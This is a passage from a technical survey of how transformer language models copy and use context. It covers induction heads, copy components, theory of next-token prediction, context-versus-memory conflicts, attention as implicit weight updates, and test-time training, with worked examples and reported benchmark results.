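| 1 billion | Ordinary only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1 billion | With snippets | −14.5% | −2.6% |

In the smallest models, copying practice made induction heads appear about three layers earlier in the network, but removing the top heads did less damage. Sabry and Belz conclude that the practice creates redundant copying heads, while training on ordinary text produces fewer heads, each of which matters more.

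The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In the middle-sized models, the gap between the effects of removing induction heads and removing random heads was larger with snippets (14.1 points) than without (10.4). A 17% improvement from removing random heads also suggests that the results are noisy. The largest model had earlier and higher peaks in induction activity without practice, although the paper's abstract reports that practice reliably increased this activity. The safer conclusion is that an induction score doesn't show how much a model depends on a head.

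Training on the snippets didn't make the models better overall. The largest model had a perplexity of 14.9 on ordinary text when trained with snippets and 14.1 when trained without them, perhaps partly because the snippets replaced ordinary text in the training data.

### Giving copying its own component

If a model had another way to copy, would it still form induction heads? Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component that predicts the next token by pointing to earlier positions. It gives each position a weight, as an attention head does, and the probability of a token is the total weight on its earlier occurrences. The model mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

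$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The model computes $\lambda$, the weight on the copy component, separately for each prediction. Suppose the copy component puts 90% of its weight on earlier occurrences of "Valdrin", the ordinary prediction gives the name a probability of 0.10, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The final probability is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.74. Training with only the usual next-token loss teaches the model when to copy.

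Godey and Artzi tested models with 1.7 billion weights on a sequence of 64 random tokens that appeared twice. Ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads. Models with the copy component copied more accurately and had 4 induction heads in the rest of the network. Where training puts the response to a repeated phrase therefore depends on which parts the model has, and the new component seems to have taken over much of the copying from the heads. But the count is based on where heads attend, so it doesn't show how much the models depend on the remaining four.

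Another experiment shows that the copy component can do the retrieval. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer questions while blocking every route from the documents to the answer except the one through this component. The models kept 90 to 97% of their accuracy when the researchers added five irrelevant paragraphs.

Part of the response is stored in the rest of the network, which computes the hidden states that the new component's queries and keys come from. When Godey and Artzi stopped the component's training signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared.

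Adding a component that copies tokens from the input may improve a language model's predictions by easing a bottleneck in ordinary training. The error signal covers tens of thousands of possible tokens, but the output layer compresses it to the size of the much shorter hidden state, and the signal loses over 99% of its magnitude. The copy component gives the signal another route with less compression. It didn't help models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is too small to cause the bottleneck. In models with larger vocabularies, it also improved predictions of words the model didn't copy. Ordinary transformers may therefore have trouble copying partly because the output layer makes copying hard to learn, even though attention can easily find the right token.

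### What low loss guarantees about longer text

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) asked whether a model that predicts the next token well will also generate convincing longer passages. Their theorem covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry information forward in a fixed-size memory.

The theorem uses tests called distinguishers. A distinguisher takes the start of a real document and the next $k$ tokens, which may be real or generated, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if "Teresa" has the wrong surname. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for generated text and how often it does so for real text, averaged over all positions in the document.

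One first chooses $k$, the largest acceptable advantage $\varepsilon$, and limits on the size $\ell$ and running time of the distinguishers. The theorem then states that minimising next-token loss can produce a model that no recurrent distinguisher within these limits can tell from real text with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. Trying two model sizes is enough with a probability of at least 90%. The required size is at most proportional to

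$$\frac{k^2(\ell + k)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

The proof shows that if a distinguisher has advantage $\alpha$, a slightly larger network can use it to reduce the probability of continuations it flags, which lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. So if no slightly larger network improves the loss by at least $\varepsilon^2/4k$, no distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.00025 nats.

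Because the advantage is an average over positions, the guarantee can miss rare errors. If "Teresa" appears once in 1,000 tokens and the model always gets the surname wrong, only about 10 of every 1,000 ten-token windows contain the error, so the advantage is at most about 0.01. Ruling out such an error would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.01, and reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on model size by 10,000.

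The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a model of a given size, with the loss measured over the whole distribution of documents rather than a finite sample. Cao and Vempala leave open how much training text would be enough. The time the model needs to make a prediction can grow exponentially with $k$, which may be unavoidable for some kinds of text. For example, a list of a large number's prime factors is easy to check by multiplying them, but finding the factors is believed to be very hard.

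It is an open question whether a similar result holds for transformers. The proof relies on saving a copy of the network's fixed-size memory and trying every possible continuation of $k$ tokens from it, but a transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text. The theorem also applies only to a fully trained model, so it doesn't explain why models learn long-range structure late in training, and it doesn't identify the cues a model uses.

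### When the context contradicts remembered facts

Weights also store particular facts, which a document may contradict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question about France that follows the statement "The capital of France is London." A model trained to predict text has to work out which city this document will name, which may not be Paris.

Bayes' rule suggests how a conflict between the weights and the text might resolve. Suppose the weights favour "Paris" over "London" by 10,000 to 1, and a sentence calling London the capital of France is 1,000 times likelier in a document that will keep calling it that than in one that won't. After one such sentence, the odds still favour "Paris" by 10 to 1. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would make them 100 to 1 in favour of "London".

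These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits two older results described in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In a 2021 experiment, researchers replaced the correct answers in passages with wrong ones, and seven models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In a 2022 experiment, models given many supporting passages almost entirely stopped relying on what they had learned in training.

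*Three Regimes* argues that such results are hard to compare because they come from different situations. In the first, the model answers from one document. In the second, the prompt explicitly calls on both the document and the model's own knowledge, and the outcome depends on how strongly and how often training exposed the model to the fact. In the third, the task determines which source the model should use. *Task Matters* (2025) also links the model's response to the knowledge a task requires.

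The wording of the context also has an effect. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* cites evidence that the outcome depends on how prominent the subject was in the training data and on how the context expresses belief or certainty. One interpretation, in terms of Bayes' rule, is that prominence strengthens the prior and a confident statement counts as stronger evidence, but these findings don't show that models calculate such odds.

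The facts a model learns in training sometimes conflict. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes contradictions within the training data from contradictions between memory and context. It measures the first by how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, and the second by how far a competing context shifts the distribution of its answers. If a model has learned two capitals for the same country, context may seem to change its answer easily only because the answer was already uncertain.

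More context can't settle every conflict between a text and what a model learned in training. In another of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. After training, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the values no longer changed independently. In one setting, even after 1,024 tokens, the model's loss was 2.309 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. The ideal predictor for the training data did almost as badly, at 2.299 bits, and the theory predicts that a gap of about 2.24 bits would remain however long the sequence became. The training distribution excluded such sources, so their prior probability was zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Large language models learn from far more varied text, so their training probably rules out fewer possibilities completely.

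## How context acts like a temporary change to the weights

The text in a model's context can affect its predictions as different weights would. In an ordinary transformer, this is only another way of describing the calculation, because no weights change. Some newer models and methods do store the context in matrices that work like weights.

### The context as a matrix

The clearest case is linear attention, which skips the softmax and multiplies each value vector by its raw score. If $q$ is the current query, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at an earlier position, the output is

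$$\sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q = M q$$

Each product $v_j k_j^{\top}$ is a matrix with a row for each entry of the value and a column for each entry of the key. The sum of these products, $M$, depends on the earlier text but not on the current query, $q$. The model multiplies $q$ by $M$ as it would by a matrix of learned weights, except that $M$ is computed from the current document.

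Suppose the first "Valdrin" in the bridge report has the key (1, 0), which records that "Teresa" came before it, and the value (3, 1), which represents the surname. Another token has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 2). Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the query (1, 0) returns (3, 1), the surname. This works cleanly because the two keys are perpendicular. If the second key were (0.6, 0.8), the same query would return (3, 2.2), a mixture of the two values. Mixing is hard to avoid in long documents, because $M$ stays the same size however much text goes into it. Ordinary attention keeps every key and value separately, but its memory grows with the text.

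Some current models combine the two. Qwen3.5 9B, one of the models on which Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace, has ordinary attention in some layers and an explicit memory matrix in others. Those other layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which updates the matrix at every token:

$$M_t = g\,M_{t-1} + b\,\big(v_t - g\,M_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}$$

$g$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and $b$ sets how strongly to write the new value. The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. If $b$ is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value replaces the old one. In a longer bridge report, a later note that pier 4 is now sound could overwrite the earlier note about loose stones, while the simple sum would return both. An attribution method has to trace credit back through all of these updates to the original words.

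### An identity for ordinary attention

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that context affects a single token in the same way as a change to the next layer of weights would. This holds even though softmax attention doesn't reduce to one matrix that works for every query.

Let $a$ be the output of an attention layer at the current token when there is no context, and $a + d$ its output with the context. The feed-forward network then multiplies this output by a weight matrix $W$. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change $\Delta W$ for which $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + d)$, and therefore $\Delta W\, a = W d$. A solution is

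$$\Delta W = \frac{(W d)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}$$

because $a^{\top} a = |a|^2$, which cancels the denominator. For example, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = (1, 0), \qquad d = (0, 1)$$

With the context, $W(a+d)$ is (1, 2). Without it, $Wa$ is only (1, 0). The difference is $Wd$, which is (0, 2), so the changed matrix is

$$W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

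and multiplying it by $a$ also gives (1, 2).

Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $a^{\top}$, so $\Delta W$ has rank one. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. $\Delta W$ has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $a$. In the example, the input (0, 1) gives (0, 2) both before and after the change.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network and goes straight into the hidden state. Dherin and colleagues account for this by also changing a vector that the network adds at the end. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to any token position and any layer, with a different change for each position.

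Many recent models have no such vector, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, put the second change into other weights. They prompted Gemma 3 1B to write a Mars weather forecast in the voice of an annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. At 32-bit precision, the changed model chose the same token at every step as the original model did with the prompt. At lower precision, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%.

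This wouldn't save any computation, because the researchers first had to run the model with the full context to find the right changes, and they had to repeat this for every new token.

### One token at a time

The weight change works only for the token it was calculated for. At another token, the attention layer has a different query and attends to different parts of the context, so both $a$ and $d$ are different. Even if $d$ stayed the same, the change could be wrong for a different $a$. In the example, shifting an input of (2, 0) by (0, 1) should give (2, 2), but the changed matrix gives (2, 4).

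Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single weight change that would work for many inputs by fitting one matrix to the exact changes for up to 100 sample inputs. In a one-layer model trained on linear regression (predicting a number as a weighted sum of other numbers), the matrix worked fairly well on new inputs. Language is much more complicated, so this doesn't show that one small change could replace a long document.

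The identity also doesn't show that the model learns from the context in the way it learned in training. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Dherin and colleagues show that one can write the changes from successive context tokens in this form, but they point out that this is true of any series of changes. If a token changes the equivalent weights by $G$, one can define the loss

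$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\sum_{r,c} G_{rc} W_{rc}$$

The gradient of the loss is $-G/h$, so a gradient descent step of size $h$ adds exactly $G$ to the weights. The loss just restates this change. The identity holds even for a model with random weights, which can't make sensible use of the context.

### When attention does perform gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made a stronger claim. They proposed that when a prompt contains solved examples, a transformer fits a small internal model to them by gradient descent as it reads.

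Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$. If $w$ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The second formula is linear attention, with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a step size of 0.4 gives $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$. The prediction for 3 is then 6, which is correct. An attention layer with the right weights would calculate the same prediction without storing $w$.

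To test whether training produces such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each. Its predictions nearly matched those from one step of gradient descent, even on larger inputs than those in training. After rescaling, its weights also matched the ones they had worked out by hand. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why by proving that a layer of this kind can't do better than one such step on this type of data.

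Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a modified version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. When each input and its answer were separate tokens, as they would be in ordinary text, a two-layer model matched only one step. The first layer seemed to copy each pair into a single position, much as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit.

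These results show that attention can perform gradient descent and that training can produce this behavior. But the models only did regression, and they matched gradient descent less closely with softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of in-context learning. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a similar construction and warns against treating it as an explanation of what practical transformers do.

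### Objections from pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the evidence doesn't apply to language models trained on ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA 7B. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

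Learning from context also differs from training in how much the order of examples matters. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's predictions can change when the examples in its prompt are rearranged. Shen and colleagues put eight examples in ten different orders and found that LLaMA's predictions varied more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them, even with training methods that depend on order.

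LLaMA's ten most likely tokens with examples in the prompt differed from those after fine-tuning on the same examples, and the difference was larger than the one caused by reordering the prompt. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 36 to 49% accuracy on four tasks, and it needed hundreds of examples to do about as well as a prompt with only a few.

This is good evidence that reading examples isn't equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against the theory that the network performs gradient descent on a small internal model. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples, while the theory involves about one step per layer. The researchers also couldn't test every part of the network that might contain such a model.

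In 2023, Dai and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt change a pretrained model's internal activity in a similar way to fine-tuning. Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison with untrained models in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). On four of five tasks, the two kinds of change to the attention output were at least as similar in the untrained models as in the trained ones. An untrained model can't learn from examples, so this similarity isn't evidence of learning. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the similarity was clearly greater in the trained model on two or three tasks, so the results don't rule out a weaker link between learning from examples in a prompt and fine-tuning.

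Deutch and colleagues also noted that in fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on the layers after it, while a model reading a prompt calculates each layer from earlier layers only. A version of gradient descent without this dependence on later layers was more similar to in-context learning, but the average similarity was still only 0.17 on one measure and 0.34 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

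The question is still open, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). A competing explanation, which requires no gradient steps, is that models infer a latent variable from the examples.

### Writing a prompt into the weights

In test-time training, a model's weights really do change in response to a prompt. Every token in a prompt except the first is a known answer to a next-token prediction, so the prompt can serve as a small training set. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, use this to change the last matrix, $W$, in the feed-forward networks of selected layers:

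1. Run the model on the prompt. At each position $t$, save $z_t$, the vector that $W$ multiplies, and $h_t$, the hidden state that enters the feed-forward network.
2. Pair each $z_t$ with a target, $P h_{t+1}$, calculated from the hidden state at the next position. The matrix $P$ comes from an earlier stage of training.
3. Find the change $\Delta W$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \big| P h_{t+1} - (W + \Delta W)\, z_t \big|^2 + \lambda\, |\Delta W|^2$$

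4. Add a multiple of $\Delta W$ to $W$, generate the answer, then restore the original $W$.

In the bridge report, the target for the vector at the first "Teresa" would reflect "Valdrin". The second term in step 3 keeps the change small. Unlike the rank-one identity, the method uses the same $\Delta W$ for every token of the answer.

The model first needs extra training on long documents, between 0.1 and 2 billion tokens, to learn $P$ and adjust to temporary changes. During this training, each token adds $(P h_{t+1})\,z_t^{\top}$ to the temporary weights. This product has the same form as the products in linear attention. Using the same sum for the prompt at test time works badly, because frequent patterns dominate it. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on RULER, a set of 13 artificial long-text tasks such as finding inserted facts, from 55.8 to 12.6. The full calculation in step 3 instead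 raised the score to 59.7.

The table shows average RULER scores for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Original | Same extra training, no temporary weights | With temporary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 71.4 |

The extra training alone made three of the four models worse, so it can't explain the gains. An earlier method with the same training data but a different target also scored below the original model in all four cases. So the target written into the weights matters, and the next position's hidden state seems to be a good choice. However, these comparisons don't separate the benefit of training with temporary weights from the benefit of changing the weights at test time.

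The evidence from real documents is weaker. On 215 multiple-choice questions from LongBench-v2, Llama's accuracy rose from 25.6% to 31.2% and Mistral's from 26.5% to 30.2%. These gains amount to only 12 and 8 more correct answers, and random guessing would score about 25%. The extra training alone raised Llama to 29.3%.

The method can also lower test scores. With 4,000-token prompts, the RULER score fell by 1.7 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen3 4B. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, Mistral's average fell by about one point, while the other models' averages stayed the same or rose slightly. Each prompt requires its own fitting step and its own changed matrices.

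### What ordinary attention fails to use

The temporary weights come from the prompt, so they can't add facts about the document. If they improve an answer, the context must have contained useful information that the model wasn't using. So even if deleting a passage doesn't change a model's prediction, the passage may still contain evidence that the same model could use with temporary weights.

The gains probably don't come just from storing facts that attention had missed. Ouyang and colleagues fit $\Delta W$ on at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt to save time, yet Llama gained 7.5 points with 32,000-token prompts, where three quarters of the text is outside that window. The temporary weights may instead help the model use what its attention heads retrieve, or adapt it to the type of text.

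Attention could miss evidence because other tokens take up most of the weight. Suppose a relevant token's score is 5 higher than every other token's. Among 1,000 other tokens, the softmax gives it a weight of 13%, but among 100,000 it gets only 0.15%. A weight of 50% would require a lead of 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and 11.5 among 100,000. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this loss of weight score dilution and prove that, in the worst case, the lead must grow with the logarithm of the context length.

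Researchers hid one bug in code or one error in a list of bank transactions, then added more of the surrounding material. The accuracy of Qwen3 models fell sharply as the input grew. Letting the models write out their reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones. Reasoning uses the same attention heads, so it can't recover evidence that none of them attends to.

One method changes only the matrices that produce queries. After the model reads the prompt once and stores its keys and values, the method updates these matrices with 32 gradient steps on the next-token loss over random 128-token stretches of the prompt. This takes about as much computation as writing 8,192 tokens of reasoning. For Qwen3 4B, the method raised average scores by 12.6 points on LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on another set of long-text tasks. The gains were smaller for summaries, which depend less on finding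 one particular passage.

Bansal and colleagues also prove that a gradient step can increase attention to the relevant token, but the proof assumes a loss that directly rewards this. In practice, the method trains the model to predict random parts of the prompt, and predicting them may not require the fact that a later question asks about. Ouyang and colleagues got much weaker results with the method on RULER. Average scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points for three models and fell by 4.7 points for Mistral. The two studies used different versions of the models and mostly different tests, so it is unclear how much of the unused information this method can recover.
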